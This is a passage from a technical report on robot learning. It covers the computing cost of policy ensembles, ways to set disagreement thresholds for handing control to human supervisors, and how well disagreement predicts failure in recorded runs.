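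Who bears the risk of exploration also matters. Pathak's robot could at worst drop some objects, which the researchers put back by hand. A car could endanger pedestrians, who don't benefit from what it learns. ActSafe keeps safety cost separate from reward, so a large exploration bonus can't outweigh harm. But a limit on average cost can still permit rare disasters. For example, a collision that has a cost of 100 and happens in 1% of runs adds only 1 to the average.

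### When the robot should learn from its handoffs

A supervisor seems to remove the conflict between exploring and stopping, because the robot can enter an unfamiliar state and then hand over control. This works well for an ensemble of policies, as it did in Menda's pendulum experiment, because the members disagree about which action to take and the supervisor demonstrates the correct one.

For dynamics models and Q-functions, the supervisor's actions may not provide the data needed to resolve the disagreement. Suppose the members disagree about what would happen if a car turned left at a junction, and the supervisor always goes straight. The recordings then show only the result of going straight, so the disagreement about turning left can remain. The trigger may fire at the same junction every day without the car learning whether its own plan was safe. Finding out would require letting the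 car turn left, which the trigger is meant to prevent.

Adding a bonus or penalty for disagreement to the robot's reward does not resolve the conflict between exploring and stopping. A bonus would lead the robot to seek out states where it must call its supervisor, quickly using up an intervention budget of 1% of time steps. A penalty would make it ask for help less often, partly by avoiding the situations it most needs to learn about. SOOPER can explore up to the point of handoff because its fallback is a program, available at every step. If a person had to rescue the robot each time it tried something new, that person would be doing much of the exploring.

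## Measured computing cost and cheaper ensembles

A robot needs the disagreement score before it acts, whether it uses the score to explore or to stop. A controller running at 20 Hz has 50 milliseconds per step to read its sensors, choose an action and decide whether to hand off. Each extra ensemble member takes some of that time and adds to the memory and training the robot needs.

### Fitting an ensemble into 50 milliseconds

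Suppose one member takes 8 ms to run, 200 MB to store and 3 hours to train on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most neural networks. Reading the sensors and sending commands take 10 ms, which leaves 40 ms for the ensemble.

| Members | Time in sequence | Time in parallel | Memory | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 ms | 8 ms | 0.4 GB | 6 GPU-hours |
| 5 | 40 ms | 8 ms | 1 GB | 15 GPU-hours |
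| 10 | 80 ms | 8 ms | 2 GB | 30 GPU-hours |

Five members run one after another just fit in the time available, while ten would take twice that time. Running them in parallel removes the delay but doesn't reduce memory use or training, and the 8 ms figure holds only if the hardware can run all of them at once.

Small networks can often be trained together on a GPU in much less time than training them in turn would take. Ghasemipour and colleagues measured the training speed of Q-functions on a single GPU, where each Q-function was a network with three layers of 256 units. Four separate networks trained at 64% of the speed of one, compared with the 25% expected from training them in turn. With 64 networks, the speed was 11%, about seven times faster than in turn. Computing time is therefore a weak argument against an ensemble of five for a robot with small networks and a GPU. Large policies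 may benefit less, because a single one may already keep the GPU busy.

### Designs that share weights

The simplest way to reduce computation is to have all the members share a trunk, which processes the input once, and give each member its own small head. The advice-seeking agent of Da Silva and colleagues had five such heads. *HumanoidNDM* (2026) describes a dynamics model for humanoid robots in which one shared network encodes the robot's recent states and actions, and each head separately predicts the next state. The heads train on different random subsets of the data, which is the only deliberate source of variety among them. If the trunk took 7 of the 8 ms in the example above and each head took 1 ms, ten members would need 17 ms instead of 80.

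BatchEnsemble lets the members differ in every layer. They share a weight matrix W, and member k multiplies it, entry by entry, by a matrix built from two vectors of its own:

Wₖ = W ∘ (vₖsₖᵀ)

The weight from input i to output j is therefore the product of the shared weight, the i-th entry of vₖ and the j-th entry of sₖ. If the shared weight is 0.8, a member with entries −1 and 1 uses −0.8, and a member with entries 1.5 and 1 uses 1.2. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 shared weights, and each member adds only 512. Ten members need 70,656 weights, compared with 655,360 for ten separate layers. The design saves much less computation because each member still computes its own output, although a GPU can process the members as one batch.

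MIMO (multi-input multi-output) widens only the first and last layers of a single network. During training, the network receives several different examples at once and must answer each one, so it develops partly separate routes for them. At run time, the robot puts the same observation in every slot and compares the answers, which the network produces in one pass. However, the routes share the network's limited capacity. Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, cite reports that such networks have difficulty fitting more than two ensemble members.

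Dropout sampling needs only one ordinary network. Engineers normally switch off random parts of a network only during training. If they leave dropout on at run time, the output varies from pass to pass, and the spread can stand in for disagreement. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017), in *DropoutDAgger*, used this a year before they turned to separate networks in EnsembleDAgger. Their rule samples N actions and computes

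p̂ = (number of samples within τ of the expert's action) / N

The policy executes the average of its sampled actions if p̂, the fraction of samples close enough to the expert's action, is at least a chosen threshold p. With ten samples and p at 0.6, at least six must be close enough. If the dropout rate is zero, all the samples are identical and the rule becomes SafeDAgger's comparison of two actions.

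On HalfCheetah, DropoutDAgger was the only method that let the learner act during training without lowering the combined reward of learner and expert. The learner improved about as fast as it did under DAgger. In a second task, where a simulated car had to leave a room using noisy distance measurements, DropoutDAgger again kept the expert's reward and produced the best learner. But the rule uses the expert's action at every step, so these results do not show how well the spread alone would work as a trigger. The saving is also partial, because ten samples need the memory and training of one network but the computation of ten.

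Dropout suits networks that trained with it, which many large pretrained policies did not. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, instead add random noise to the weights of a finished policy:

W′ = W + (σ/√d) ABᵀ

Here d is the number of inputs to the layer, σ sets the strength of the noise, and A and B are random matrices with 64 columns each. For a square weight matrix with 2,048 rows, A and B together contain 262,144 numbers, a sixteenth as many as a full noise matrix. The robot carries out the original policy's actions and uses the perturbed copies only to measure disagreement.

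This design needs no training, but that means nothing has taught the copies to agree in familiar states, and if the noise is too strong, they disagree everywhere. Lee and Har set the noise level σ to 0.6 in their main simulated tests but had to lower it to 0.1 for a physical arm. At 0.3, the score no longer separated the arm's failed runs from its successful ones. They found the right setting using 30 recorded runs, ten of them failures, so an engineer who uses this method may have to let the robot fail a few times first.

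### What the members lose by sharing

Members that share a trunk also share its mistakes, so the cheaper designs can turn individual error into shared error, which disagreement cannot reveal.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) measures the effect of sharing a trunk in a robot dynamics model whose original design copies only the heads. It compares fully separate members with three shared-trunk ensembles, all predicting up to 100 steps ahead. At 100 steps, the ratio of error to ensemble spread was about twice as high for the shared-trunk ensembles as for the separate members. About seven percentage points more of the true values also fell within one standard deviation of the separate members' prediction. The test used only four held-out trajectories, but the separate members beat each of the three shared-trunk ensembles by more than the minimum effect the researchers had fixed in advance.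 A lower threshold would correct for this factor of two if it were the same in every state, but it may be larger in some states than in others.

Results on control benchmarks are mixed as to how much this matters. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested three designs that need less computation in place of the separate Q-functions in their MSG method. The table gives training speed as a percentage of a single network's.

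| Design | 4 members | 64 members |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 64% | 11% |
| BatchEnsemble | 72% | 29% |
| MIMO | 90% | 61% |
| Several heads on one trunk | 92% | 88% |

On the running robots of the D4RL benchmark, the lower-compute designs were competitive when they had four members, and BatchEnsemble was the best of them. On the maze tasks, they failed at most settings, with either four or 64 members. Four separate networks scored 46.8 and 58.2 on the two data sets for the largest maze, well below the scores of 64 separate networks. But they were more reliable than 64 members of any lower-compute design, and they trained faster than 64 members of BatchEnsemble or MIMO. An engineer without the computing power for many separate networks may do better to train a few than to use a lower-compute design with many members.

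Nguyen and colleagues got better results from Q-functions that share weights as in BatchEnsemble. Their method averaged 83.6 over 15 D4RL data sets, compared with 74.4 for PBRL, which uses separate Q-functions. It needed 17.8 seconds per thousand training steps and 0.97 GB of GPU memory, compared with 103 seconds and 1.8 GB for PBRL. Sharing weights explains only part of the difference, because their method also updates the policy half as often and favours recorded actions, while PBRL spends time sampling unfamiliar actions. All 15 data sets came from running robots, and Ghasemipour and colleagues had also found that designs needing less computation were adequate on those. The two studies therefore do not really conflict, though neither tested handoffs.

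### Large robot policies

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, which are large policies that take camera images and a written instruction. These models output several future actions at once, called a chunk, and the robot carries out some or all of the chunk before it requests the next. The time limit then applies to each chunk instead of each step. At 20 Hz, a chunk of ten actions lasts 500 ms.

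*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) reports the computing time of a disagreement score for policies that build each chunk from random noise in ten steps. The score compares how the ensemble members would adjust a partly built chunk, at one or more of those steps and from one or more noise samples. The table gives the results on a physical robot arm. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing would score 0.5.

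| Members | Steps compared | Noise samples | Added time | Total, relative to the policy alone | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 4 | 8 | 251 ms | 2.48 | 0.78 |
| Two | 4 | 8 | 89 ms | 1.53 | 0.73 |
| Two | 1 | 8 | 49 ms | 1.29 | 0.72 |
| Two | 1 | 1 | 32 ms | 1.19 | 0.70 |
| One and a perturbed copy | 1 | 1 | 29 ms | 1.17 | 0.68 |

These ratios imply that the policy alone takes about 170 ms, so it would miss a 50 ms deadline even without an ensemble. With four members, the total is about 420 ms, which fits within a ten-action chunk if the robot can compute the next chunk while carrying out the current one.

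Each extra member added roughly 85 ms in the full comparison. Ten members would add at least 750 ms, and probably more because the score compares every pair. If half of all runs failed, going from the fastest version to four members would reduce misjudged runs from 32 to 22 in a hundred. The perturbed copy was only 3 ms faster than a second trained member under the same settings, so its main advantage is that it needs no training. Lee and Har did not time their own version, but in their simulated tests most of the benefit came from the first perturbed copy. The chance that a failed run scored higher than a successful one was 0.852 with one copy and 0.866 with four.

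Training compute matters more when the robot keeps learning, because every member of an ensemble then has to be retrained. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) compared ensembles of two policies with a kernel score in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*. The kernel score uses a single policy and measures how far an observation lies from that policy's training data. They fine-tuned the policy in 15 rounds, each on a few demonstrations selected using the score. The ensemble version of Römer's score needed about 15 extra GPU-hours, including 4 for the second policy's initial training, while the kernel score needed 15 GPU-minutes.

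After training, scoring 500 starting conditions took 38.8 GPU-minutes with the two policies and 0.8 with the kernel score, which used 2.2 GB of GPU memory. The kernel score was about as good as the two policies at choosing which cases to pass to a stronger policy. This is the most serious computational argument against ensembles, though it comes from one fairly small policy and one set of simulated household tasks.

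The two policies took about 4.7 seconds per starting condition, over fifty times the 89 ms that Römer and colleagues report for two ensemble members. The studies used different policies and settings, and Keller and colleagues took their times from the logs of whole computing jobs. A designer should therefore trust comparisons within a study but measure the delay on the robot's own computer.

A method can also save storage without saving time. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps one policy and stores a range of plausible values for the weights of its last layer. For the SmolVLA policy, this range takes up 75 MB, while a second copy of the policy would take 1.2 GB. In the paper's failure-detection tests, storing the range took about 1% as many parameters as an ensemble, or fewer.

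However, turning the range into a score is slow. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues timed two versions, and the faster one took 3.38 seconds per decision on SmolVLA, which plans 50 actions at a time, and 1.85 seconds on a larger policy that plans ten. Its memory use on SmolVLA peaked at 4.6 GB, so the method saves storage but not memory at run time. They also timed five other scores that need only one trained policy, and each took at least half a second, which is ten steps of a 20 Hz controller.

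The option that needs the least extra computation is to reuse what the policy already computes. In *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) score how sharply the path from noise to finished chunk bends, which takes no further passes through the network. Across nine settings, this score caught an average of 69% of failures at a target false-alarm rate of 10%. The best method that drew extra chunks from the same policy, usually 32 per decision, caught 58%. Rao and colleagues did not compare the score with separately trained policies. The score also misses confident mistakes made earlier in the network. In one simulated kitchen, it stayed low throughout while the policy misread its instruction and turned on the wrong burner instead of turning off the right one.

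### When a slow score is still useful

A robot can usually wait five seconds before it starts a task. It can use a score computed in that time to decide whether to request help immediately, and an engineer can use the score to choose which demonstration to collect next. But the score cannot predict a cup slipping halfway through the run. In Keller and colleagues' study, about 44% of the variation in success after ten rounds of training was between repeated runs from the same starting condition, which no score computed before a run can predict.

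During a run, a slow score describes a state the robot has already left. Even an arm moving at 5 centimetres a second travels about 9 centimetres in 1.85 seconds. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues argue that the extra computation is worthwhile where missing a failure is worse than deciding more slowly. That is reasonable for an arm that can safely hold still until the score arrives, but a car or a running robot cannot safely stop to wait. Even for the arm, pausing for 1.85 seconds before every half-second chunk would make the task take nearly five times as long.

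One compromise is to compute a fast score for every chunk and run the slower one only when the fast score is fairly high. This saves time, but the slower check never runs on failures that the fast score misses completely.

Published timings usually give a typical delay on a powerful GPU, but a robot's controller has to allow for the longest delay on the onboard computer. If a score normally takes 40 ms but takes 60 ms on one step in a hundred, a 20 Hz controller misses its 50 ms deadline every five seconds on average. The designer has to decide whether the robot should then repeat its last action, act without a score or stop.

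None of these studies timed the handoff. If a person needs two seconds to respond, cutting the added scoring time from 89 ms to 29 ms shortens the total delay by only 3%, which hardly justifies a drop in balanced accuracy from 0.73 to 0.68. The 60 ms saving matters more for an automatic brake that acts on the next control step, because it is longer than a full step and a car at 50 km/h travels 83 centimetres in that time.

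## Setting the threshold against the supervisor's time

The designer has to decide how high the disagreement score must be before the robot hands off control. The score has no natural scale that determines this, as Young's formula and Hoel's very different thresholds showed.

Designers set the threshold from data. They can choose it to limit how often the robot calls the supervisor, match the moments when a driver took over, limit false alarms, or catch a given share of mistakes.

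### From a budget to a threshold

Hoque and colleagues measure what a trigger costs its supervisor with a formula for burden:

B = C × (L + I)

Here C is the expected number of times per run that the supervisor takes over, I is the expected number of actions per intervention, and L is the total delay, in time steps, of switching to the supervisor and back. When switching is slow, the number of interventions matters more than their length. If an arm acts 20 times a second and switching there and back takes two seconds, L is 40. Four interventions of 10 steps each then take 4 × (10 + 40) = 200 steps, or ten seconds, although the supervisor steers for only two seconds. A single intervention of 40 steps takes 80 steps.

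Their method, ThriftyDAgger, therefore budgets calls. The designer names a share α of time steps on which the robot may ask for help, and the program sets

threshold = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores in all states the policy has visited

With α at 1% and 10,000 past states, the threshold is the score that 100 of them exceed. The rule needs no labels and no recorded failures, and it works for a score in any unit.

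The rule limits the supervisor's time less strictly than it appears to. ThriftyDAgger applies it separately to disagreement and to risk, so with a 1% target the two tests together can fire on up to 2% of past states. The rule also does not limit how long each intervention lasts. In the peg-threading task described earlier, the target was 1% of steps, but the supervisor supplied 4,153 actions in 10,000 steps of training. And because the threshold is a quantile, it flags the same share of past states whether the policy never fails or fails constantly.

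Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, derive a switching rule from costs instead of a budget. In their model, if the machine has not asked for help, a person's attempt to take over pays only when

p × saving > h

where the saving is how much less the rest of the run would cost under human control, h is the cost of the attempt, and p is the chance that the person really does take over. With h at 0.3, the saving has to exceed 0.43 for an attentive person with p at 0.7, and 1.0 for a distracted one with p at 0.3.

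They simulated a drone descending to a target altitude. Their rule had an average cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 for constant human control and 45.6 for constant automatic control. A rule that switched to the person whenever the error exceeded a fixed threshold had a cost of 55.3. It changed control 0.92 times per run, compared with 1.8 for their rule, so frequent switching does not explain its higher cost. A program with known costs and a known p stood in for the person, so the test shows that a badly chosen threshold can be worse than never switching, but not how often this happens with real supervisors.

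### Reading the threshold from a driver's takeovers

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, take the threshold from a person's sense of danger. A driver watches the policy, takes over when the car seems unsafe, and hands control back once it is safe again. At each takeover, the program logs the ensemble's doubt,

doubt = √(v₁² + v₂²)

where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the members' steering and speed commands. After training, the threshold is the mean of the last quarter of the log. Kelly and colleagues leave out the older entries because they come from policies that resemble the final one less closely.

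The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Kelly and colleagues tested the finished policy in simulation, starting it from similar positions with doubt either below or above the threshold. Per kilometre, it had 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures when it started below the threshold, compared with 7.5 collisions and 12.1 road departures when it started above.

They also trained policies on a physical car, with a simulated road and obstacles and a safety driver monitoring the car. On five obstacle layouts, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. A DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and a cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. Those two policies drove only about a kilometre each, and Kelly and colleagues warn that this is too little data for firm conclusions. The policies also drove without handing off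 control, so the comparison tests the training method but doesn't test the trigger.

Kelly and colleagues tested the threshold by mapping the doubt of a policy trained on the car. They checked whether low-doubt points were free road and high-doubt points were obstacles or off the road. Over 40 random layouts, the threshold set from the takeovers was close to the best on every measure they used. Raising it by a fairly small factor made dangerous areas count as safe, and lowering it made safe areas count as dangerous.

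Averaging the doubt at past takeovers can set the threshold too high to catch all of them. If the last four takeovers happened at doubts of 3, 4, 6 and 7, the threshold is 5, and the trigger would not have fired at 3 or 4, even though the driver saw a need to act both times. The driver was also already watching the road, and a person who starts paying attention only when the alarm sounds would need it earlier.

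### Many checks in one run

A threshold that looks strict at a single step can be lax over a whole run. Suppose the score exceeds the threshold on 1% of safe steps, and the robot checks it 175 times per run. If the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.99¹⁷⁵ ≈ 0.83

To reduce this to 5%, the designer would need a rate of about 0.03% per step, or one false alarm in 3,400 checks.

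Another remedy is to call the supervisor only after several alarms in a row. If the checks are independent, requiring two in a row cuts the chance of a false call during a run from 83% to about 1.7%, and requiring three cuts it to about 0.02%. But successive scores are rarely independent, because a robot sees almost the same scene from one step to the next. If the false alarm rate is still 1% but each alarm has an 80% chance of continuing at the next step, the false alarms come in clusters. The chance of a false call during a run is then about 30% when one alarm is enough, and requiring three in a row reduces it only to about 20%. Assuming independence therefore overstates both the chance of a false call when one alarm is enough and the benefit of requiring several.

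Waiting for three alarms also delays every justified call by two checks. The delay is a tenth of a second for a robot that checks 20 times a second, but one second for a robot that checks once per half-second chunk of actions.

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) add up the score over a sliding window of recent steps instead of judging each step alone, so that one stray value matters less. Their scores measure how unfamiliar the observation is and how scattered one policy's sampled actions are, but the technique would work equally well for ensemble disagreement. When they used single steps, the alarm flagged most of the successful runs. The window greatly reduced these false alarms and delayed detection only slightly.

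A stricter threshold for returning control also reduces the number of calls. Suppose the score on successive steps is 3, 5, 3.5, 4.5, 3, 5 and 1.5, and L is 40. With a threshold of 4 in both directions, the supervisor takes over three times for one step each, and the burden is 3 × (40 + 1) = 123. If control returns only when the score is below 2, the supervisor takes over once for five steps, and the burden is 40 + 5 = 45.

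ThriftyDAgger sets its two risk thresholds far apart. With a 1% budget, the robot calls for help when its risk is in the top 1% of past values. It regains control only when its risk is below the median and its action differs from the supervisor's by less than the average gap in the states the supervisor has visited.

### Conformal thresholds from successful runs

Conformal prediction sets the false-alarm rate for the whole run directly. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

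1. Record M successful runs of the finished policy under normal conditions.
2. Find the highest score in each run.
3. Choose δ, the acceptable share of successful runs with a false alarm.
4. Sort the M highest scores from low to high, and use the one in position (M + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the threshold.

With 50 runs and δ at 10%, the position is 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, which rounds up to 46, so the threshold is the 46th-lowest score. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall into any of the 51 gaps below, between and above the old scores. Five of those gaps lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5/51, or 9.8%. This limit holds however strongly the steps within a run depend on each other, because the method compares whole runs.

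Guaranteeing a rate of 5% takes at least 19 successful runs, and guaranteeing 1% takes at least 99. Römer and colleagues used 50 runs for each simulated task but only ten for each physical one, which is too few to guarantee any rate below 1 in 11. The guaranteed rate is also an average over all the sets of runs that the designer might have recorded. With one particular set of 50 runs, the true rate could easily be 6% or 14%.

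The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a trigger that never fired would satisfy it. Römer and colleagues say that a similar guarantee for detecting failures would require recorded failures, which can be dangerous to collect. The false-alarm guarantee also no longer holds when conditions change, which is when a robot is most likely to need help.

Römer and colleagues compared three kinds of threshold on five tasks, raising an alarm only when both scores were too high. The constant threshold is the one described above. The band adds a margin to the average score at each step, so it can be stricter at steps where scores are normally low. The stepwise threshold treats each time step separately and has no guarantee for the whole run. The last column gives the average time of correct alarms as a share of the maximum run length.

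| Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Stepwise | 91% | 35% | 30% |

These figures are averages over values of δ from 1% to 10%, so even the two guaranteed thresholds caused more false alarms than intended. Römer and colleagues attribute this to test runs with unfamiliar objects and positions, which the guarantee does not cover. They also trained and calibrated one of their scores on the same runs, which technically breaks the guarantee's assumptions. The stepwise threshold gave a supervisor more time to react, but it caused a needless call in about one in three successful runs.

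### When the policy or the conditions change

A threshold suits only the ensemble and conditions that produced the data used to set it. Disagreement can fall as training continues or when conditions change, as with the slippery floor in Khan and Šiljak's study, so an old threshold may stop triggering handoffs even though the policy still makes mistakes.

Recomputing the threshold as a quantile of recent disagreement returns the rate of help requests to its target, even if the robot is failing more often. If a warehouse robot with a target of 1% of steps moves to a building where every state is unfamiliar, it will at first ask for help far more often than that. Once most of its records come from the new building, the threshold rises until the robot again asks on 1% of steps, even if it is failing on half of them. Detecting this problem requires information about the robot's mistakes, which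 has to come from a supervisor.

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, use the supervisor's corrections to adjust the score during a run. Their method, ConformalDAgger, places an interval around each action of the robot, with a margin q on either side. Whenever the expert supplies an action, the program updates the margin:

new q = q + (γ/p)(miss − α)

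Here miss is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, α is the intended share of misses, γ is a step size, and p is the probability of receiving an expert action at that step. With α at 0.1, γ at 0.5 degrees and p at 0.2, a miss widens the margin by 2.25 degrees and a hit narrows it by 0.25, so nine hits cancel one miss. Zhao and colleagues prove that the share of misses approaches α in the long run, however the expert behaves. They acknowledge that robot runs are short, so the guarantee may be of little use within a single run.

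The robot calls the expert when the interval is wider than a threshold. Zhao and colleagues chose this threshold by hand so that the robot would ask few questions at first. Their method therefore calibrates the score but not the threshold.

In their simulation, a robot arm carried a cup to a goal, and after five rounds the expert began to prefer a different goal. With their method, the expert's share of control rose at once from about 20% of steps to about 60%. With EnsembleDAgger, which used three members, it stayed near 30%. The robot's surroundings had not changed, so nothing caused the members to disagree about the old goal. When the expert's preference stayed the same, or only the robot's starting position changed, the two methods performed about equally well.

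Zhao and colleagues found a similar difference when a person switched from straight strokes to zigzags while a physical arm wiped a line off a whiteboard. In both tests, the expert also gave unrequested corrections at random on 20% of steps. Real supervisors are more likely to step in when the robot is wrong, so the program would count too many misses for its value of p and make the interval too wide.

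Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues (2025), in *ASkDAgger*, adjust the threshold itself. When their robot asks for help, it shows the teacher its plan, such as which bolt to pick up and where to insert it, and the teacher marks the plan as good or bad. The designer chooses one of three targets: the share of bad plans that the robot should ask about (sensitivity), the share of good plans that it should carry out without asking (specificity), or a minimum success rate for robot and teacher together. For a sensitivity target, the program then does the following:

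1. Take the most recent scores, going back far enough to include at least 15 plans that the teacher marked as bad.
2. Shift the older scores to allow for the trend in scores as the policy learned.
3. Fit a curve that gives the probability of a bad plan at each score, and use it to fill in random labels for the plans that the teacher never saw.
4. Find the threshold that would have met the target. Repeat with new random labels, and use the median threshold.

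The robot also asks about a random share r of its plans, because otherwise it would get labels only for high scores. These random checks catch some bad plans too, so the threshold itself needs a sensitivity of only

s = (target − r)/(1 − r)

For a target of 90% and r at 20%, s is 87.5%.

In a test with handwritten digits, the method tracked nine sensitivity targets and nine specificity targets. It also stayed close to a 90% sensitivity target on simulated pick-and-place tasks and on a physical arm that inserted bolts into a model engine. The digit classifier's score came from 16 dropout samples and the robots' score came from a single network, so none of these tests used separately trained ensemble members.

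A sensitivity target does not limit the number of requests. If the score were unrelated to the robot's mistakes, the robot would have to send the teacher 90% of all plans to catch 90% of the bad ones. The method suits decisions that are seconds apart, since no teacher could approve 20 actions a second.

Each way of setting the threshold needs new data when the policy changes, and the cost differs widely:

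| Basis of the threshold | New data needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile of past scores | Scores from the new policy | No supervisor time |
| Driver's takeovers | New takeovers | Constant watching, and longer for a better policy |
| Conformal prediction | New successful runs | About 83 attempts for 50 successes, if 60% succeed |
| ConformalDAgger | Expert actions during each run | 20% of steps in the tests, plus requests |
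| ASkDAgger | Random checks of plans | 180 extra requests per 1,000 plans, if the robot would have asked about 100 |

The 60% is the success rate of Römer and colleagues' block-stacking policy under familiar conditions. Someone has to watch those 83 attempts because the trigger is not yet ready. In the last row, checking the threshold takes more of the teacher's time than answering the requests it was meant to limit. A designer could reduce r once the policy is stable, but the program would then take longer to detect a change.

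### A few supervisors for many robots

With a fleet, a fixed threshold can produce more requests than there are people to answer them. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) therefore gives each robot a priority score at every step and sends any free person to the highest-ranked robot that has no help. If 25 robots ask and ten people are free, the tenth-highest score becomes the effective threshold. Each person has to stay with a robot for a minimum time, which prevents rapid switching much as a stricter return threshold does.

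They judge each ranking by its return on human effort:

(people/robots) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

One version sends people first to robots whose ensemble variance is above a threshold, in order of variance, and then to robots that are stuck, for example after a fall. The proposed version, C.U.R., helps stuck robots first, then uncertain ones, then those with a high estimated risk of getting stuck. At the start of training, it leaves stuck robots waiting so that people can spend their time demonstrating.

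In simulations with 100 robots and ten supervisors, C.U.R. had the highest return on all three tasks, up to 8.8 times that of other methods. This suggests that disagreement alone is a poor way to divide supervisors' attention, because a robot that has fallen needs help even if its ensemble agrees. In a physical test with four robot arms and two people, the advantage was small. Hoque and colleagues suggest that people often chose at random between equally good ways to push a block, which made the robots uncertain even when they needed no help.

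The simulated supervisors were programs that moved between robots without delay. That assumption has a large effect on how many people a fleet needs. Suppose each of 100 robots asks for help on 1% of the steps it takes alone, and each intervention lasts five steps. On average, about five people are busy at any time, so ten are plenty. If switching to a robot adds a delay of 40 steps to every intervention, the average rises to about 31 people.

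## Recorded runs: how well disagreement predicts failure

A disagreement threshold is useful only if disagreement is higher in runs that fail than in runs that succeed. To check this, researchers let a policy act without help, record the ensemble's disagreement at every decision, and note whether each run succeeded. They then work out when each trigger they are comparing would have fired.

### Measures of a good alarm

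If 5 runs in 100 fail, a trigger that never fires is correct on 95% of runs. Most of these studies therefore report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures the trigger catches and the share of successful runs in which it doesn't fire. A trigger that never fires scores only 0.5 on this measure.

Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting half. Suppose two failed runs score 5 and 3, and three successful runs score 1, 2 and 4. The failed run has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. With a threshold of 2.5, the trigger catches both failures and flags one success, for a balanced accuracy of 0.83. With a threshold of 4.5, it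 catches one failure and flags no successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.75.

Neither measure gives more credit for earlier warnings. Römer and colleagues introduced one that does, called timestep-wise accuracy, for FIPER, their 2025 method for predicting failures. Each failure the trigger catches scores 1 minus the alarm time as a fraction of the longest possible run, and each missed failure scores 0. The measure is the mean of the average failure score and the share of successful runs with no alarm. A trigger that catches every failure and raises no false alarms scores 0.75 if it always fires halfway through the longest possible run, and 0.5 if it always fires at the very end.

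Differences in run length can make a score look better at predicting failure than it is. Researchers usually give each run the highest score it reached, and a failed run often continues until time runs out, while a successful one stops when the task is done. The highest of 20 random numbers exceeds the highest of 10 others two-thirds of the time, so a score of pure noise would have an AUROC of 0.67 if failed runs were twice as long as successful ones. Römer and colleagues saw a stronger form of this effect in triggers that add up the score from the start of a run. These triggers did much better on tasks where failed runs lasted longer, and their alarms came late. Comparing scores on the same recordings reduces the problem because the extra length helps them all.

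### Deriving velocity-field disagreement

Comparing sampled actions can cause false alarms even when the ensemble members have learned the same policy. If two members are each equally likely to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and they sample their actions independently, they choose different sides half the time.

In their 2026 work on large robot policies, Römer and colleagues compare the members while they are still building an action. Their method applies to flow-based policies, which start from a chunk of random numbers and turn it into a chunk of actions in small steps. Flow time, s, runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished actions). At each step, the network takes in the robot's observation and the partly built chunk x, and outputs a velocity v, which is the direction and speed at which the chunk should change. With ten steps, the update is

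new x = x + 0.1 v

During training, the program mixes a recorded chunk x₁ with noise x₀ to get x = (1 − s)x₀ + s x₁, and the network learns to predict x₁ − x₀. When different recorded chunks could have produced the same mixture, the network learns the average of their x₁ − x₀ values.

The aim is to measure how far the members' distributions of finished chunks differ. The score K from the start of this report does that, but it needs the probability of each chunk, which is very expensive to compute for a flow-based policy. The derivation replaces those probabilities with velocities:

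1. Replace the comparison with the ensemble's average by comparisons between pairs. The divergence from one distribution to a mixture is never more than the average divergence to the mixture's parts, so K ≤ (1/M²) Σᵢⱼ KL(pᵢ‖pⱼ).
2. Start from the noise. At s = 0, both members have the same distribution, so their divergence is zero. The final divergence is the sum of all its changes between s = 0 and s = 1.
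3. Find the rate of change. Probability moves with the chunks and is never created or lost, which gives d/ds KL = E[(v₁ − v₂) · (g₁ − g₂)]. Here g is the slope of the log-probability at x, and the average is over the chunks that member 1 builds.
4. Express the slopes through the velocities. For this way of mixing in noise, g = (s v − x)/(1 − s). Both members are at the same x, which cancels, so g₁ − g₂ = (v₁ − v₂) s/(1 − s).
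5. Substitute this into step 3 and add up over flow time:

KL(p₁‖p₂) = ∫₀¹ [s/(1 − s)] E‖v₁ − v₂‖² ds

For two bell curves of equal width σ, the integral comes to (μ₁ − μ₂)²/2σ², the same value that the direct formula gives.

A robot approximates the integral with a sum over a few steps. The weight s/(1 − s) is 0 at the start, 1 halfway and 9 at s = 0.9, so disagreement about a nearly finished chunk counts most. Römer and colleagues found that leaving out late steps hurt failure detection more than leaving out early ones. In the obstacle example, the two members predict the same velocity for every partly built chunk, so the score is zero. The score would be high if one had learned only to go left and the other only to go right.

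The equation holds exactly for ideal velocities, which trained networks only approximate. A score built from differences between ensemble members also cannot detect errors they all share. Römer and colleagues fine-tuned most of their ensembles from a single pretrained policy, so the members may share such errors.

### How many failures it caught

Römer and colleagues tested two-member ensembles on three sets of recordings. They used conformal prediction on successful runs to set each threshold, aiming for false alarms in about 10% of successes.

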